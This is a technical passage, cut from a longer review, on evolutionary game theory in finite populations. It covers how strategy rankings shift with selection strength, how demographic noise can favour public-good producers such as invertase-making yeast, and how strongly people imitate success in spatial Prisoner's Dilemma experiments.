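The last column shows that the result has limited practical importance. Gradual evolution leads towards y only if C″ is larger than nB″. In Molina and Earn's example C″ is much smaller, so 0.2571 is a tipping point: mutants who contribute slightly less do better below it, and those who contribute slightly more do better above it. A population evolving in small steps would not normally reach this contribution, and the result concerns only whether a population already there would stay. The inference matters more between 5 and 9, where gradual evolution does lead to y, but it is less certain there because the stability of y depends on the process.

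### Rankings that change as selection strengthens

Small mutations automatically make selection weak. In most other models, researchers assume weak selection, partly because it simplifies the mathematics. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), a review of cooperation on networks, explains that they can then calculate small effects accurately, using neutral drift as a baseline. The results are often applied to populations where payoffs matter more than these models assume.

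In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu and colleagues asked whether strategies keep the same order of long-run abundance as selection strengthens. The order stays the same for two strategies in pairwise games if players imitate each other based on payoff differences, but it can change with three strategies.

The opening example is a public goods game with punishment. Groups of five form in a population of 100. Cooperators contribute 1, the group's contributions triple, and all five members share the result equally. Defectors contribute nothing. Punishers contribute 1 and also pay 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on a defector. Mutations are rare, so everyone in the population nearly always plays the same strategy.

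If each punisher fines every defector in its group and fitness is e^(β × payoff), the population spends these shares of its time in each state:

| β | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 42.2% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.02 | 46.2% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| 0.05 | 42.2% | 16.1% | 41.8% |
| 0.1 | 23.1% | 5.3% | 71.6% |

As selection strengthens, defectors rise from last place to first, mainly because punishers earn more than defectors only when there are at least 32 punishers. Under weak selection, a lone punisher's descendants can drift past that number, and the punisher's chance of replacing a population of defectors is slightly above neutral. At β = 0.1, that chance is only a quarter of the neutral one.

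Stronger selection doesn't protect punishers from cooperators, because the two earn the same when there are no defectors to punish. A population of punishers can therefore drift to cooperation, which defectors then invade easily. A weak-selection analysis would correctly show that punishment is favoured at β = 0.01, but that result doesn't hold at β = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues then drew two million random payoff matrices for each number of strategies, with a population of 30. At least one pair of strategies changed places in more than a quarter of games with three strategies, more than half with four and nearly all with eight. Random matrices show how common such changes are among all possible games, but games designed to study cooperation may behave differently.

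Checking very weak and very strong selection isn't enough to determine how strategies rank in between. Wu and colleagues proved that for any selection strength and any large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap ranks in abundance at that strength, even though all three are equally common at both extremes.

Wang and Durrett (2019), in a follow-up with the same title, let N grow while holding Nβ fixed. In one game of the rock-paper-scissors type, strategy 3 is the most common when Nβ is small, but strategy 2 overtakes it when Nβ is about 2. Under strong selection, strategies 1, 2 and 3 have long-run shares of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. The ranking can change because it depends on sums of payoff differences under weak selection but, in this type of game, on products of payoffs under strong selection.

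Even with two strategies, the order can change if more than two players interact. Wu and colleagues give a three-player example in which the order stays the same under one imitation rule but reverses under another, although the two rules respond to payoff differences in almost the same way.

Some conclusions still hold under stronger selection. *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (2023) models groups that rarely exchange migrants, and finds that selection does not favour cooperation. With exponential fitness, this conclusion requires weak selection but does not require Nw to be small.

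*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that cooperation in repeated games is essentially absent at selection strength β = 0.1 for every population size examined. Cooperation is high when β is between about 100 and 1,000, and collapses when selection is stronger still. A weak-selection analysis would miss the whole range in which cooperation succeeds.

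### Four ways to say that selection favours cooperation

When selection is not weak, even the question needs more care. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, studied "producers", who pay a cost to benefit their neighbours, and "non-producers", who don't. They distinguish four meanings of "selection favours producers":

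| | Compared with no selection | Compared with slightly weaker selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Producers alone** | A producer's chance of takeover is above its neutral value | That chance is rising as selection strengthens |
| **Producers against non-producers** | A producer's chance of takeover is above a non-producer's | The producers' share of long-run time is rising as selection strengthens |

The left column contains the two meanings of "favoured" introduced at the start. Under weak selection, the two measures in each row agree, because the only comparison available is between no selection and slightly more than none. Under stronger selection, all four measures can differ.

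McAvoy and colleagues convert payoff to fitness with e^(β × payoff). They prove that, apart from the value of β, this is the only continuous, non-decreasing function for which adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff does not affect who reproduces.

One example is a star of ten players under birth-death updating. Each producer gives up 1 unit of payoff and creates a benefit of 5, which its neighbours share equally. An outer player's only neighbour is the hub, so the hub receives the whole benefit from each outer producer. Mutations occur at birth, so most new producers appear at the hub, where most offspring land. Other players' offspring soon replace them there, so a neutral mutant's chance of taking over is 2.2% instead of 10%.

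Working through their formulas gives:

| β | Producer's chance | Non-producer's chance | Above neutral? | Chance rising? | Above rival? | Share of time rising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Just below 2.2% | Just above 2.2% | No | No | No | No |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 7.3% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.007% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | Almost 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
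| 1 | 1.8% | Almost 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

At β = 1, selection makes producers less likely to take over than they would be under neutral drift, but it makes takeover by non-producers almost impossible. With rare mutations, the population would therefore consist of producers nearly all the time. Selection thus favours producers if judged by how common they are in the long run, but not if judged by how easily they spread.

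McAvoy and colleagues call the intermediate range a "sweet spot". A hub that produces and has several producing neighbours gets a far higher payoff than anyone else, so its offspring soon fill the star. But a lone producer reduces its own payoff and receives nothing, so the population reaches the arrangement with a producing hub and several producing neighbours only if selection is weak enough for chance to matter.

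In a star of 2,000 players, the producers' chance of takeover peaks at nearly 140 times its neutral value. Because the neutral value is about one in two million, the peak is about one in 14,000, which is still lower than the one in 2,000 chance of a neutral mutant in a mixed population of the same size.

The measures also disagree if producers lose 1 for each neighbour and give each neighbour the full benefit of 5. In the star of ten, a producer's chance of takeover is then below neutral at every selection strength, but under strong selection it is higher than a non-producer's. This advantage is much weaker than the success in the previous example. It begins at a β of about 1.15, where each type's chance of taking over is below one in a trillion, so a population would practically never switch. If mutants are equally likely to appear anywhere in the star, non-producers have the better chance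 at every selection strength.

Replacing random payoffs with their averages can also give the wrong answer when selection is stronger. McAvoy and colleagues compared two kinds of giving on a ring of ten players under death-birth updating, with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. If producers split the benefit between their two neighbours, they are more likely to take over than non-producers at every selection strength. If they give all of it to one neighbour chosen at random, the average payoffs are the same and so is the result under weak selection, but non-producers are more likely to take over once selection is strong enough.

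The difference arises at the boundary between the two types. Suppose a producer dies next to a pair of non-producers, and its two neighbours, one of each type, compete for the empty place. With equal splitting, the producer earns 3 and the non-producer earns 2, so the producer almost always wins under strong selection. With random giving, the non-producer sometimes receives the full 4, while the producer then earns at most 3. Non-producers can therefore spread in some of these contests under strong selection, even though their average payoff is lower.

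## Populations that grow when their members cooperate

Almost every model so far keeps the population size N fixed, as the Moran process does. But cooperation can raise the number of individuals that an environment supports. Yeast cells, for example, release an enzyme called invertase that breaks sucrose down into simpler sugars. Populations of producers reach higher densities. Most of the breakdown happens outside the cell, so neighbours that make no invertase benefit too.

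Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, studied a model in which producing puts an individual at a disadvantage, and producers always lose to non-producers if the population is infinite. In a finite population, random births and deaths (demographic noise) can make a single producer more likely to take over a population of non-producers than a single non-producer is to take over a population of producers.

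### A public good that raises the population size

In this model, each individual either produces the public good at a fixed rate or doesn't produce it at all. Let x and y be the densities of producers and non-producers, and q the density of the public good. Without noise, they change as follows:

- **Producers:** dx/dt = x[b(1 − ε) + rq − κ(x + y)]
- **Non-producers:** dy/dt = y[b + rq − κ(x + y)]
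- **Public good:** dq/dt = px − δq

Here b is the baseline birth rate and ε is the fraction of it that producers give up. The public good adds rq to everyone's birth rate, and crowding causes deaths at a rate of κ(x + y). Producers make the good at rate p, and it decays at rate δ.

Both types get the same benefit and suffer the same crowding, so a non-producer's growth rate is always bε higher than a producer's. In an infinite population, non-producers therefore take over whenever both types are present at the start, and the population shrinks as they spread.

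Let N_A be the average size of a population of producers and N_B that of a population of non-producers. If the cost is small, N_A/N_B is about κδ/(κδ − pr). (The model only makes sense if κδ is larger than pr. Otherwise the population could grow without limit, because the benefit never levels off.)

### How noise helps producers

The effect is easiest to see when production costs nothing. Without noise, the population then settles at the size its mix of types can support, and the mix never changes. With noise, four things happen:

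1. Random births and deaths change the share of producers. The average change is zero.
2. Crowding quickly brings the population to the size that the new mix supports. It affects both types equally, so the share stays the same.
3. A mix with more producers supports a larger population, so a rise in their share adds more producers than an equal fall removes.
4. The number of producers therefore tends to rise, although their share does not.

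Suppose the environment supports either 100 non-producers or 200 producers. When half the population are producers, the model gives a population of 133, including 67 producers. Raising the producers' share to 60% adds 19 producers, while lowering it to 40% removes only 17.

If producing carries no disadvantage, a single newcomer's chance of taking over is one divided by the size of the population it enters, which is 1/N_B for a producer among non-producers and 1/N_A for a non-producer among producers. The second chance is smaller because the producer population is larger, so a single newcomer makes up a smaller share of it.

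Constable and colleagues proved that these two probabilities hold in a broad class of models in which two types use their environment equally well but affect it differently. The main restriction is that no single event may change the numbers of both types, as would happen if one type ate the other.

### How large a cost producers can bear

When production has a cost, noise and selection push in opposite directions. On average, the density of producers changes according to

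dx/dt = bx(1 − x/K)[F(x)/R² − ε],

where K is the density of a population of producers, R² is the area the population occupies and F(x) is positive whenever producers enlarge the population. The push from noise, F(x)/R², weakens as the area grows, while the cost ε stays the same.

The takeover probabilities in the paper imply that, approximately,

ρ(A)/ρ(B) = (N_A/N_B) × e^(−εN_B).

The first factor is the producers' advantage from a larger population, and the second is the accumulated effect of the cost. A producer therefore has a better chance of taking over than a non-producer if

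ε < ln(N_A/N_B)/N_B.

The cost of cooperating has to be small because its effect grows exponentially with population size, much as the effect of selection in the Moran process depends on Nw, the product of population size and selection strength. The advantage of cooperating depends only on the ratio of the two population sizes, which stays the same as the area grows.

Constable and colleagues chose illustrative values based on yeast: a small patch that holds 28 non-producers or 302 producers, and a cost of 6%. The first row of the table is for this patch, and the others are for patches with 2 and 10 times its area.

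| Non-producers alone | Producers alone | Highest cost at which producers have the better chance | Producer's chance of takeover at 6% | Non-producer's chance at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 302 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 56 | 604 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 280 | 3,020 | 0.85% | 0.0000003% | 0.6% |

In the smallest patch, a producer is twice as likely to take over as a non-producer. Producers no longer have the advantage once the patch can hold about 40 non-producers.

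Even in the smallest patch, selection favours producers in only one of the two senses introduced at the start. They do better than their rivals, but their 1.4% chance is below the 3.6% they would have without a cost. The result also depends on starting with a single mutant in a population that has settled at its usual size. If the patch starts with equal numbers of both types, producers win only about 30% of the time.

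The 6% figure comes from a measurement of how much production slows yeast reproduction. In the model, however, the 6% reduction applies only to the baseline birth rate, which accounts for about a tenth of births in a population of producers. If it applied to all of the producers' births, the same method would give the condition ε < 1/N_B − 1/N_A. The limit would then be 3.2%, so non-producers would have the better chance even in the smallest patch.

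### Many small patches

A population of 28 is unrealistically small for yeast, but a large population can consist of many small patches. Constable and colleagues modelled a grid of patches with migration so rare that each migrant's descendants either take over a patch or die out before the next migrant arrives.

Producers then have a second advantage, because their patches hold more individuals and send out more migrants. This doubles the highest cost they can bear:

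ε < 2 ln(N_A/N_B)/N_B.

For the yeast values, the limit rises from 8.5% to 17%. If the cost applied to all reproduction, the limit would rise from 3.2% to 6.5%, just above the measured cost. At a cost of 6%, producer patches convert non-producer patches about 22 times as fast as non-producer patches convert them. A single producer then has about a 1.4% chance of taking over the grid, however many patches there are, while a non-producer's chance is practically zero.

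On the networks discussed earlier, cooperators benefit from having other cooperators as neighbours. Here everyone in a patch shares the public good equally, and producers benefit because patches with more of them hold more individuals. This doesn't require patches of a single type, since producers became more common in a simulation of 10,000 patches even though nearly every patch contained both types for most of the run.

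With so many patches, random changes largely average out across them, and the producers' share of the whole population rises smoothly. This rise depends entirely on random changes within patches, though an observer could mistake it for ordinary selection in favour of producers.

The effect weakens if individuals or the public good move between patches too easily. With enough movement, the grid behaves like one large population and non-producers outcompete producers. The reversal still occurred in simulations of 16 patches with movement rates estimated for yeast.

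### Earlier models and the size of the effect

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, had already found the reversal in a modified Moran process. The population size varies between N_B and N_A, with births more frequent when there are more altruists and deaths more frequent when there are more selfish individuals. If altruists have a relative disadvantage of s, a simple estimate gives them the better chance of takeover when

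s < 1/N_B − 1/N_A.

This is the same limit as for the yeast model with a cost on all reproduction. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade also found that the effect is stronger in a chain of colonies with little migration, and that a selfish mutant's chance of taking over the chain approaches zero as the number of colonies grows.

Houchmandzadeh (2014), in *Noise driven emergence of cooperative behavior*, used a version of the Wright–Fisher process in which the number of cooperators determines the size of the next generation. Cooperators have the better chance if

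2s × (average population size over all shares of cooperators) < ln(N_A/N_B).

The three conditions give these limits on the cost, assuming for the 2014 model that population size rises linearly with the share of cooperators:

| | From 90 to 100 individuals | From 28 to 302 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Houchmandzadeh and Vallade, simple estimate | 0.11% | 3.2% |
| Houchmandzadeh | 0.055% | 0.72% |
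| Constable and colleagues, one patch | 0.12% | 8.5% |

For a small increase in population size, the models give nearly the same limit, except that the 2014 limit is half the others because random changes per generation have half the variance when everyone reproduces at once. For a tenfold increase, the limits differ widely because they depend on the population size at intermediate mixes of cooperators and defectors, and on which births the cost of cooperating reduces.

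Houchmandzadeh suggests that the evolution of cooperation may not be a puzzle once theory includes this effect. That is hard to accept for large, well-mixed populations, because if cooperation enlarged a population of one million by 10%, cooperators could bear a fitness disadvantage of only about one part in ten million.

### Larger populations also produce more mutants

McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, objected to judging success by takeover probabilities alone, because this ignores how often mutants appear. Suppose every individual has the same small chance u of mutating per unit of time. If producing has no cost, a population of producers generates N_A × u non-producers per unit of time, each with a 1/N_A chance of taking over, so it switches type at a rate of u. Because population size cancels out, a population of non-producers switches back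 at the same rate, and the population spends half its time in each state.

When production has a cost and mutations are rare, the population in the yeast model spends about e^(−εN_B) times as long with producers as with non-producers, a ratio below 1 for any positive cost. In the patch that holds either 28 non-producers or 302 producers, producers would prevail only about 16% of the time, even though a single producer is twice as likely to take over as a single non-producer. In a population of fixed size, the time spent with each type and the chance that a single mutant takes over favor the same type, because both types produce mutants at the same rate.

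The relevant measure therefore depends on how new types arrive. If they come from outside at the same rate whatever the population size, producers would hold the patch about two-thirds of the time. Constable and colleagues acknowledged that larger populations produce more mutants and left a model with mutation to later work.

The objection matters less when there are many patches. The extra mutants favour non-producers by a factor of about 11 in the yeast example, but each additional patch multiplies the producers' relative chance of taking over the grid by about 22. This assumes that mutations are much rarer than migration. McLeod and Day also accept that altruists can have an advantage between groups if they increase the number of migrants.

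### Why turnover matters as well as size

McLeod and Day then asked which mixes of the two types a population spends most time in when mutations keep bringing back both. Random changes in the share of altruists depend on T/n, where n is population density and T is turnover, the birth rate plus the death rate per individual. These changes are smaller when the population is larger and less frequent when turnover is lower. When altruism has no cost, the population spends more time at mixes where T/n is low, because random changes move it away from them more slowly.

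The result depends on how altruists help others:

- **Fewer deaths.** The population grows and turnover falls, so noise always favours altruists.
- **More births.** The population grows but turnover rises too, so noise can favour either type.

In the model of Constable and colleagues, turnover is proportional to population density, so turnover divided by density (T/n) is the same at every mix of producers and non-producers. McLeod and Day found that in this case noise favours neither type once the model includes mutation, so any fitness disadvantage from producing leaves producers less common.

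The reversal returns in a version where McLeod and Day added the same constant to everyone's birth and death rates. This changes turnover but not growth, so the deterministic equations stay the same. In one example, as altruists go from absent to universal, the population becomes six times as dense and T/n falls by two-thirds. With a small enough cost and habitat, altruists are in the majority more than half the time. In this version, mutations must also be frequent enough, because when they are very rare, any cost leaves altruists less common in the long run.

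The deterministic equations therefore cannot show whether noise will reverse selection. Two species with the same growth rates could have different outcomes if one has more births and deaths than the other.

Bhat and Guttal (2025), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics for Finite Populations and the Noise-Induced Reversal of Selection*, derived a replicator equation for populations of varying size. Apart from random fluctuations and mutation, a type with share s changes at the rate

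ds/dt = s[(growth rate − average growth rate) − (turnover − average turnover)/N].

The first difference is ordinary selection. The second favours types with lower turnover than others in the same population, and it disappears as N grows. Bhat and Guttal call this second effect the direct effect of noise and identify it with bet-hedging, in which a type benefits from less variable reproduction. They distinguish it from an indirect effect, which arises because the amount of noise depends on the population's size and mix of types.

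In the yeast model the direct effect is negligible, because producers and non-producers in the same population have nearly equal birth and death rates. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits in finite populations* (2024) extends the theory to traits that vary continuously and likewise treats McLeod and Day's mechanism as distinct from the one in bet-hedging.

### Evidence from yeast

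Constable and colleagues compared their model with a 2008 experiment by MacLean and Brandon, who grew two kinds of yeast together on an agar plate, one that makes invertase and one that doesn't. The non-producers started at 1% of the population and declined instead of spreading. They were undetectable after around 800 generations.

This agrees with the model, but other mechanisms could also explain it. Cells on a plate tend to stay near their relatives, so producers could have benefited from clustering. The model also leaves out the fact that yeast keeps some of the sugar it releases, even in well-mixed cultures.

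During the experiment, a mutant appeared that made about 1.5 times as much invertase as ordinary producers. It established colonies, but in separate tests it had no clear advantage over ordinary producers. The model can reproduce this pattern if the extra production burdens the cell disproportionately, for example if 1.5 times the output triples the burden. The mutant can then do better than non-producers but not better than ordinary producers.

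Some predictions could distinguish the two explanations. Models based on clustering predict more cooperation on a surface than in a volume, whereas noise can favour producers in either. Changing the patch size would be a more direct test, because doubling the patch area should halve the highest cost that producers can bear.

Simulations in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of whole-group trait altruism in microbial populations* suggest that when nutrients are very scarce, altruistic microbes can take over a single population by chance, but selfish mutants can still invade it afterwards. Altruism can evolve when the nutrient supply is also patchy and groups mix from time to time.

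## How strongly people imitate success in experiments

Most of the finite-population effects described so far depend on the product Nw. Researchers can easily count the members of a real group, but they have to infer its selection strength from how its members change their behaviour.

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured how strongly 400 students, in 25 groups of 16, imitated success. Each group played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 25 rounds on a virtual four-by-four grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, players made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, two defectors earned €0.10 each, and a defector earned €0.40 against a cooperator, who got nothing. This is a donation game with a cost of €0.10 and a benefit of €0.30,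 with €0.10 added to every payoff. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

### Imitation and random switching

Fifteen of the groups kept the same neighbours throughout, which gave Traulsen and colleagues 5,760 choices to analyse. They started with a rule called "imitate the best", under which each player adopts the choice that earned the most among their neighbours and themselves. At first, 38% of choices broke this rule, and that share fell by about 4% per round.

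They then estimated how the chance of switching depends on payoffs. For each player, they took the most successful neighbour who had made the opposite choice and fitted the formula

chance of switching = 1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is that neighbour's earnings in the round minus the player's own, in euros. The best fit was β = 1.20, with an error of 0.25. By this formula, a player switches 77% of the time if the neighbour earned €1 more, 50% if they earned the same and 23% if the neighbour earned €1 less.

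Some players had nobody to imitate, because all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Defectors in this position still switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though the figure for cooperators comes from only 45 cases. Traulsen and colleagues treat such switches as the equivalent of mutation and note that they are far more common than most models assume. Some were probably deliberate, since a cooperator among cooperators may defect to earn more or because they expect a neighbour to defect soon.

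Masuda cites this experiment as evidence that selection among people is fairly weak, saying that subjects failed to imitate the best about 30% of the time. The original paper doesn't give that figure. Its fitted failure rate starts at 38%, passes 30% at about the seventh choice and ends near 16%, averaging 25%. Masuda's number is therefore a reasonable approximation of the failure rate, but it doesn't measure selection strength. With only two options, half of all random choices match the rule by chance, so a failure rate of 38% means players were choosing at random about 76% of the time.

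### How much of this is really imitation

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that about 75% of choices matched the most successful one in the neighbourhood. But the most successful choice was nearly always defection, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be imitating. When the researchers randomly reassigned the neighbours in the data, which rules out real imitation, the share of matching choices was only slightly lower, although the difference was statistically significant.

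An experiment with 169 players on a single grid gave an even weaker result. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) found apparent imitation in more than 70% of choices, which was no more than chance would produce. No player reported having copied the best neighbour. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, while those who had just defected showed no such tendency.

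Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested imitation more directly in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* They had 144 people play for 50 rounds in groups of 16, on the same kind of grid. Five groups could see what their neighbours earned, and four could see only what their neighbours chose. If people copy success, payoff gaps should affect their choices more when earnings are visible.

Each extra point in the payoff gap raised the log-odds of switching by 0.064 when players could see their neighbours' earnings and by 0.026 when they could not, so about 40% of the effect remained without that information. Payoff gaps are also related to other things players could see, such as their own earnings and the number of cooperating neighbours. A selection strength estimated from payoff gaps alone, like the 1.20 above, may therefore overstate how much people imitate success.

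### Converting the estimates

A value of β can be interpreted only if the unit of payoff is known. Traulsen and colleagues measured payoffs in euros, while Grujić and Lenaerts used points worth €0.02. Both added up the payoffs from four games per round, whereas the models in earlier sections use the average payoff per game. To compare the results, it helps to multiply the slope per euro by four and then by the cost of cooperating in one game, so that a payoff difference of 1 equals that cost.

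| | Traulsen and colleagues | Grujić and Lenaerts, earnings visible | Grujić and Lenaerts, earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per euro of a round's earnings | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Cost of cooperating in one game | €0.10 | €0.02 | €0.02 |
| Slope per unit of cost | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Switching at equal payoffs | 50% (fixed by the formula) | 29% | 29% |

Players who could see earnings in the second experiment responded to payoff gaps almost three times as strongly per euro as those in the first, but about half as strongly per unit of cost. People may judge a payoff gap relative to the stakes, in which case neither number would apply to a game with different payoffs.

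In the models, a takeover depends on how much more often low earners copy high earners than the reverse. If players switch half the time at equal payoffs, the ratio of these two chances is e^(β × payoff gap), the same as in a Moran process where fitness is e^(w × payoff) and w equals β. If players switch only 29% of the time at equal payoffs, the same slope β produces a larger ratio. The slope of 0.26 then corresponds to a w of about 0.37, assuming that all of this switching is imitation.

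So w is 0.48 for the first experiment. This conversion assumes that people would respond to a randomly chosen person, as in the Moran process, just as they do to their most successful neighbour.

In a group of 16, Nw is 7.7, with a range of 6 to 9 if β varies by one error margin either way. In a group of 1,000, it is 480. First-order results that require a small Nw don't apply to either group. Selection would have to be nearly 80 times weaker to bring Nw down to 0.1 among 16 players. Traulsen and colleagues also warn that selection was too strong for weak-selection results to hold.

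Other results from earlier sections also change at this selection strength. The snowdrift game with a benefit of 1.5 would fixate slowly in populations of about 17 or more, and committed cooperators would have to make up about 38% of the population for a quick takeover in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Masuda suggested that w = 0.1 might be realistic, which makes the highest possible fitness 1.2 times the lowest when T = 2. In the experiment, the ratio is nearly 7.

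### Why the grid made no difference

The network results in an earlier section suggest that fixed neighbours should help cooperators. To test this, Traulsen and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours after every round in the other ten groups. Cooperation started at about 70% with both fixed and changing neighbours, and did not differ significantly between the two afterwards.

One experiment used a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 3, but the large-population rule requires the ratio to exceed the number of neighbours, which was four. Grujić and Lenaerts chose a ratio of 5 to satisfy that rule and expected 45–60% cooperation, but observed 30–40%. Their game did not meet the condition for small networks, which for 16 players with four neighbours each requires a ratio above (16 − 2)/(16/4 − 2) = 7.

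That alone can't explain the low cooperation, since both conditions assume weak selection and rare mutation. Random switching also breaks up the clusters that cooperators depend on. Grujić and colleagues' 2012 simulations used rules fitted to the experiment, and a fixed grid didn't promote cooperation in them even in much larger populations. The grid helped only if players always copied their best neighbour and never explored.

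### From fixation to average share

Frequent random switching also makes fixation the wrong thing to measure, because any takeover would end almost immediately. If each of 16 defectors has a 25% chance of switching, the chance that all of them still defect in the next round is 1%.

Fixation probabilities can still predict long-run behaviour if a mutant's descendants nearly always die out or take over before the next mutation. Let u be the chance that a player picks a strategy at random, and N the number of players. According to Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, this requires u to be far below 1/N². For 16 players, 1/N² is 0.4%, and for 1,000 it is one in a million. In the experiment u was about 50%, counting the half of random picks that leave the player's behaviour unchanged.

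A better measure is each strategy's average share of the population over a long time. Under weak selection, and if random switching is equally likely in both directions, A has the larger average share when

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

This rearranges to N(a + b − c − d) > 2(a − d), which is the earlier condition for A to be more likely to take over than B. In a large population, it becomes the condition for risk dominance, not the one-third rule.

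The condition doesn't contain u, and the proof by Antal, Nowak and Traulsen shows why:

1. Suppose the two sides are equal. A's payoff advantage when there are j A players is then exactly B's advantage when there are j B players.
2. The process therefore looks the same if the labels are swapped, so each strategy has an average share of one half, however often players switch at random.
3. Raising a or b helps A at some mixes and harms it at none, so it pushes A's average share above one half. Raising c or d does the opposite.

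In the game (10, 3, 11, 1), for example, cooperation is more common than defection in populations of 19 or more, equally common at 18, and less common at 17 or fewer. The argument holds at any selection strength if behaviour depends only on payoff differences, as it does with exponential fitness. The argument requires weak selection if fitness equals 1 − w + w × payoff.

With a third strategy, the amount of random switching can change which strategy is most common. In their 2009 paper on games with several strategies, Antal and colleagues added "loners", who earn nothing and give nothing, to the Prisoner's Dilemma (10, 1, 11, 2). Under weak selection in a large population, cooperators are most common if Nu is below 2 and defectors if it is above 2. Cooperators replace loners much more easily than defectors do, which helps them when takeovers decide the outcome. When all three strategies are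 always present, defectors earn the most.

### When population size stops mattering

For two strategies, the general formula in that paper also gives the size of the effect. In a large population with small Nw, A's average share is approximately

1/2 + Nw(1 − u)(a + b − c − d)/[8(1 + Nu)].

When Nu is far below 1, the deviation from one half grows in proportion to Nw. When Nu is large, N cancels out and the deviation depends on w/u. Frequent random switching then keeps bringing back both strategies, so the population has little time to drift far from its average.

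The 400 students played a game with payoffs (3, 0, 4, 1) in units of the cost. The table gives exact results for this game in a mixed population under the Moran process with exponential fitness and w = 0.48.

| | N = 16 | N = 1,000 | Infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nw | 7.7 | 480 | – |
| Chance that a single cooperator takes over, u = 0 | 0.008% | Practically zero | – |
| Average share of cooperators, u = 0.5 | 38.6% | 39.3% | 39.3% |

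When players switch strategies at random that often, an infinite-population model that includes mutation predicts the average share of cooperators well, even for 16 players. The replicator equation without mutation predicts no cooperators, so leaving out random switching causes a much larger error here than assuming an infinite population.

The dependence on w/u also makes it hard to infer selection strength from average behaviour. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, simulated populations of 100 and looked for values of w and u that reproduce the average offer (30–50% of the sum) and average minimum demand (20–35%) seen in experiments. Many combinations reproduced them, and higher mutation rates required stronger selection.

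The result also depends on how mutants choose their strategies. In the main simulations, mutants chose offers and demands uniformly between 0 and 100%, which pulls the averages towards 50%. *Mutation-selection equilibria for the ultimatum game* reports that offers and demands are considerably lower if mutants stay close to their parents' strategy, and that matching the laboratory averages then requires extremely weak selection. In another simulation model, from *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a high mutation rate worsened the fit to experimental patterns.

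The average-share condition has a similar weakness, because it assumes that random switching favours neither strategy. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) contains a comparable result for a different update rule. Symmetric mutation leaves the threshold for majority cooperation unchanged and only makes the change around it more gradual. Asymmetric mutation, however, can produce a cooperative majority even when payoffs favour defection.

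Real cooperators and defectors may not be equally likely to switch strategies when their payoffs are equal. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted separate curves for the two groups, cooperators switched about 53% of the time at equal payoffs and defectors only about 31%. This bias favours defection whatever the payoffs, so cooperators could meet the average-share condition and still be in the minority.
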